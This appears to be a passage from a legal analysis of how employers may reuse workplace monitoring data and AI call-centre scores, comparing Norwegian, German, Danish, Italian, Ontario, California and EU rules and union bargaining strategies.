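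In early 2010 managers heard that lorries were standing still for long periods. They also noticed that an apprentice had claimed a lot of overtime for 31 March. The finance manager compared his time sheet with the log and found four long stops totalling two hours and 59 minutes. The apprentice admitted that he and the driver had taken unauthorised breaks. The company then checked other time sheets in the same way, asked the driver to explain discrepancies on nine days, and dismissed him in June.

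Four of the five judges held that comparing the log with the driver's time sheets was unlawful. They considered how far the new purpose differed from the old one, whether it put the driver at a disadvantage, and whether he could reasonably have expected it. In their view, planning routes was clearly a different purpose from looking for one man's misconduct.

The company had neither promised the drivers that it would not use the log to check on them nor told them that it would. Someone had briefly raised the question at the meeting where the company introduced the system. The majority thought that workers can normally expect an employer not to use their data for checks unless it has expressly told them beforehand that it will. A worker in a similar case may therefore not need to prove that the employer made a promise, which is often the hardest part of documenting drift.

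The majority acknowledged that the case was not clear-cut. The log contained nothing private, and the company had a specific suspicion. The fifth judge, Noer, thought these facts made the check lawful, because the law let an employer reuse data for an incompatible purpose if its legitimate interest outweighed the worker's privacy.

The driver won the argument about purpose but received no remedy. The lower courts had refused to exclude the log as evidence, and he had not appealed against the ruling that upheld his dismissal. The Supreme Court denied him compensation because the breach of privacy was not serious and the company had good reason to suspect him. He had to repay 2,880 kroner in overtime and still owed the company 519,134 kroner for its costs in the lower courts.

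The judges recognised that this result could encourage employers to break the rule. An employer could search its records unlawfully, use evidence of any misconduct it found, and keep quiet if it found none. The judges pointed out that the data-protection authority could fine employers. The authority had not fined Avfallsservice, but had said it would consider fines in similar cases in future.

The majority also thought Avfallsservice could probably have used the reports for checks from then on if it followed the proper procedure and told its staff. Similar reasoning would let a call centre use next year's coaching scores to evaluate workers if it announced the change in time, but it could not use last year's scores that way.

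### An overtime shift at a German foundry

Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) faced a similar problem in *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023). A team spokesman in a foundry had signed up for an overtime shift on 2 June 2018. He entered the site that day, but his employer alleged that he left before the shift began and still intended to be paid for it. After an anonymous tip, the employer watched recordings from a clearly visible camera at the gate, which it said showed him leaving. It dismissed him in October 2019, though he insisted that he had worked the shift.

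The regional court ruled for him. It relied partly on a 2007 works agreement (a binding agreement between the employer and the elected works council) that ruled out evaluating data about individuals. The agreement covered the electronic attendance system at the gates, not the camera. In a parallel case about the same site, the regional court also held that workers could expect the employer to look only at video files no more than 96 hours old, according to Betriebs-Berater (2022), a German law journal. The court considered it normally inappropriate to view recordings more than a year old to detect working-time fraud.

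On 29 June 2023, the Federal Labour Court overturned the ruling on the foundry worker's dismissal. It held that courts should normally admit recordings from open surveillance as evidence of deliberate misconduct, even if the employer has not fully complied with data-protection law. The worker knew about the camera and, if the allegation was true, chose to cheat anyway. The judges made an exception for serious intrusions, such as cameras in toilets or changing rooms, or constant surveillance that workers cannot escape.

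The judges also held that an employer and a works council cannot stop a court from considering evidence, because only the legislature can change court procedure. Nor can the two agree in advance to make it much harder for the employer to dismiss someone immediately for serious misconduct. The judges doubted that the 2007 agreement was meant to protect deliberate fraud, and did not decide how far an employer can commit to a works council not to use data.

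The ruling weakens works agreements that forbid evaluating individuals, but does not make them useless. The case concerned deliberate misconduct, and a worker who scores 60 per cent for empathy or is slow to learn the refund rules has not deliberately broken any rule. The judges also suggested the result might have been different if the employer had lulled the worker into believing that it would not record or store deliberate misconduct. A promise that recordings are only for coaching is closer to such an assurance than a warning sign at a gate is, although the court did not accept that the attendance agreement had given the foundry worker one.

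The German court also described the purpose of the monitoring more broadly than the Norwegian court did. It found no change of purpose because it took the camera's purpose to be protecting the employer's legitimate interests and enforcing its legal claims. If the Norwegian court had described the bin log's purpose that broadly, checking a driver's overtime might have counted as part of the original purpose. A union that wants purpose limitation to protect its members should therefore get the employer to write down a narrow purpose, and preferably a list of excluded uses.

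The video would still have been admissible if using it in court had counted as a change of purpose. The judges relied on a March 2023 decision by the EU's Court of Justice, under which national law can allow courts to use personal data for a new purpose when this is a necessary and proportionate way to enforce civil claims. If an employer collected the data unlawfully, the worker may still be able to claim damages and a regulator can fine the employer, but neither remedy necessarily gets the worker her job back.

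The foundry worker won only an interim reference, a document describing his work and conduct, and he won it because the employer had not properly argued that part of its appeal. The Federal Labour Court sent the dismissal claim back for another hearing, so it did not decide whether he had cheated.

### A Danish agreement on control measures

*GPS used to monitor an employee* (2013), a summary by the law firm Plesner, describes a 2013 Danish case about an electrician. In 2011, his managers called him to a meeting and showed him a report based on the satellite tracker in his company car. The Danish Industrial Court found that using the tracker to monitor his effective working time had broken a national agreement on control measures between the main union and employer confederations.

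The Danish judges decided whether the employer had broken the agreement, while the German judges decided whether an agreement could keep evidence out of a dismissal case. An employer can be found to have broken an agreement even where that agreement would not keep the data out of court. Unions therefore have reason to challenge the use of the data as a breach of the agreement, instead of waiting to object when the employer produces it in court.

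### Italy and Ontario: notice without a limit on later use

Some laws leave employers free to reuse monitoring records if they tell workers enough. Italy amended its Workers' Statute in 2015 to allow this. Employers still need an agreement with union representatives, or official permission, to install cameras and other equipment that could monitor workers from a distance, but they don't need either for attendance systems or the tools people use to do their jobs. They can use information from all of these sources for any purpose connected with the employment relationship, including discipline, if they adequately explain how the tools work and how they carry out checks, and comply with privacy law.

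An Italian call centre could therefore use its software's records against staff if it had clearly warned them. If it had told them the records were only for coaching, it would find it hard to show that it had explained its checks adequately, and the GDPR's compatibility test would also apply.

Ontario requires less of employers. Since 2022, those with at least 25 employees have needed a written policy stating whether, how and in what circumstances they monitor staff electronically, and for what purposes they may use the information. But under the same law, this duty does not limit an employer's ability to use what it collects. An employer could list coaching as its purpose, use the same records to discipline a worker, and still comply with this part of the law. If the worker's contract or another law restricted the use of the records, the written policy could help her show what the employer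 had told staff.

### California's rule on automated discipline

California's newest law, which passed on the second attempt, regulates decisions rather than the reuse of monitoring records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first attempt, SB 7, in October 2025. It covered automated decisions in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. According to HR Dive, Newsom shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected to notices that would cover "even the most innocuous tools" and to restrictions he considered too broad. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and called for a more targeted approach.

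The objection to notices was reasonable, because if employers had to notify workers every time software helped plan a shift or score a call, workers would probably stop reading the notices, including any about a dismissal.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who had written SB 7, tried again in 2026 with SB 947. Farmers and software companies opposed it. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill targeted low-risk uses and created compliance burdens and legal risk. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) from McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

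By then lawmakers had narrowed the bill considerably. The table compares the final law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), with the March version, as described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's analysis, *SB 947* (2026).

| Subject | March 2026 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must check the decision | Whenever software helped with discipline or dismissal | Only when the employer relied primarily on the software |
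| What the check involves | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which can use the software's own data |
| Pay | Limits on using data about individuals | No specific limit |
| Customer ratings | Not the only or main data behind employment decisions | No specific limit |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of the worker's data | A description of the data |
| Workers' own right to sue | Yes | No |
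| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |

Under the final law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom to ask for more information.

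The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce something like a score or recommendation, if the output helps people make decisions that materially affect others. It excludes databases, calculators and tools that manage access to buildings or computers.

These exclusions matter in the committee's own example of a man fired by a machine. A laid-off manager had not renewed Mr Diallo's contract in a new computer system, so the system cut off Mr Diallo's entry pass and accounts. The company took three weeks to find out why, and he lost three weeks' pay. No human oversaw the dismissal, but a system that merely acts on an expired contract may not count as an automated decision system under SB 947.

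### Whether SB 947 would protect coaching scores

Suppose a call centre in California tells its staff that AI scores are only for coaching. In 2028 a manager finds that one worker averages 72 per cent and wants to dismiss her for falling below 80.

A manager may not dismiss a worker solely because of the score that software gives her calls. But if he asks a colleague to review some of the calls and the colleague agrees with the software, he can dismiss her and send the required notice. He can do this even if the employer promised to use the scores only for coaching, because SB 947 does not limit an employer to the purposes it originally stated.

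The manager can even use the coaching notes to support the score, because the law accepts supervisors' evaluations and personnel files as corroboration. If the worker told her coach in March that she had been curt with a customer, and the coach wrote it down, the manager can cite that note. Under AT&T's contract, too, what a worker says in a coaching session can be used against her.

Now suppose that she deserves 80 per cent, but the software mishears her because of her accent. A reviewer who listens to the calls should notice, and the employer would then have to drop the score, but one who reads only the transcripts will be relying on the software's errors and may confirm the wrong score in good faith. The law lets the employer corroborate a score with the data that produced it and does not expressly require anyone to listen to the calls. The worker may have a better claim under California's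 rules against discrimination by automated systems, which took effect in October 2025, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an article by CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers.

Relying on the same data is sometimes reasonable. If the software has flagged a worker for hanging up on a customer, the recording is the best evidence of whether she did. A sole-basis clause that requires evidence from another source better protects workers against a faulty system, but it could also protect a worker who clearly hung up.

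The manager could also avoid the review by giving the score less weight. The law does not define relying "primarily" on a system. If he said that the score had counted for 40 per cent of his decision, and attendance and customer complaints for the rest, he could argue that the law required no corroboration or notice. If the authorities brought a case and showed that the employer had used such a system, the employer would have to prove that it had not relied primarily on the system or that it had followed the rules. But a worker who receives no notice may never learn that the software played a part, so she may not know to complain.

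SB 947 does not require a review before an employer uses a score to refuse a promotion or cut a bonus. The March version might not have protected a worker's bonus either, because it allowed employers to use data directly related to the tasks they had hired someone to do, and call scores arguably are such data. It is less clear whether SB 947 requires a review before a layoff. A worker laid off because of her score could argue that this was a "termination decision", a term SB 947 does not define.

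Workers cannot sue under SB 947, according to McNerney's office, so enforcement depends on the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors. The penalty is $500 for each violation. If a proper review cost $150, to use an invented figure, an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping the review when the chance of being caught was below 30 per cent. If someone brings a case, courts can also award damages and legal fees, which could cost the employer much more than the penalty.

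### Bans on inferring emotions

Newsom signed AB 1883 on the same day. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), California employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from measurements of employees' nervous systems. The law sets no starting date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, which would be 1 January 2027.

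Banning emotion analysis protects workers more simply than a promise about how the scores will be used, because an employer cannot put a score in an appraisal if it never produced one. The final law expressly leaves other monitoring alone, although the Farm Bureau had described the bill as severely restraining productivity monitoring. An employer can still count keystrokes, time calls and check whether a worker read out the required warning.

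Some call-centre scores will be hard to classify. Software that concludes from a worker's voice that she is angry infers her emotional state, while software that checks whether she said "I'm sorry to hear that" only detects words. A tool like the one Kaiser tested on its nurses, which rated empathy and tone, could be classified either way, depending on whether it judged what a nurse felt or how she spoke. It is also unclear whether an employer may estimate a customer's mood, because the law refers to tools used on employees but to the emotional state of "an individual", who could be a customer.

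The ban in the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret it as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or face, but not from written text alone, a limit that California's wording doesn't have. A program that reads only the transcript could therefore be lawful in the EU.

The Commission's guidelines also allow an employer to use emotion recognition for a worker's personal training if the results do not reach personnel managers and cannot affect the worker's assessment or promotion. These conditions come close to a legal ban on using the results to evaluate workers. A call centre relying on this exception would need something like the airlines' gatekeeper, since it would be hard to show that the results could not affect an appraisal if team leaders could open them. But the guidelines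 are not binding, and a court could interpret the ban on emotion recognition at work more strictly.

### European rules on decisions

The GDPR already gives people some protection against decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Like SB 947, it lets a manager make the final decision using a software score.

The AI Act will require employers that use AI to evaluate performance or decide on promotion and dismissal to meet duties that include human oversight and telling workers about the system. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. They will not stop employers from evaluating people with AI. An employer could comply fully and still break a promise that its scores were for coaching. The worker would then have to rely on purpose limitation or her contract.

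The Platform Work Directive goes further for people, such as delivery riders, who find work through digital platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state and on their private conversations, and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It does not cover ordinary call centres. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers more generally, but the request does not itself change the law.

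### Union agreements that cover AI

Californian unions can offer employers a waiver of SB 947 in contract negotiations. The law does not apply to workers under a collective agreement that clearly waives it, covers wages and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management", a term the legislature did not define.

A union could offer the waiver in exchange for a clause limiting AI scores to guidance. If the clause also barred employers from using the scores in decisions about pay, promotion and layoffs, it would protect members far better than the law, which permits all of these uses. But a union could also accept a vague promise that a human would review important decisions. Its members would then lose the written notice and the labour commissioner's help in return for a protection that an arbitrator might interpret narrowly. No dispute over such a waiver can arise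 before the law takes effect in July 2027.

Older monitoring clauses may not cover AI scoring software. An employer could argue that a program that scores a stored transcript is not "monitoring" anyone. A clause for AI scoring should therefore name the recordings, transcripts, scores and summaries, and cover any later analysis of them. Otherwise, an employer that had promised not to use the scores might run the transcripts through a different program and use those results instead.

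The German ruling gives unions a reason to negotiate the deletion of recordings as well as limits on their use, because a court may admit a recording even if the employer had agreed not to evaluate it. If the foundry had deleted its video after 96 hours, it would have had no footage of the gate to use as evidence.
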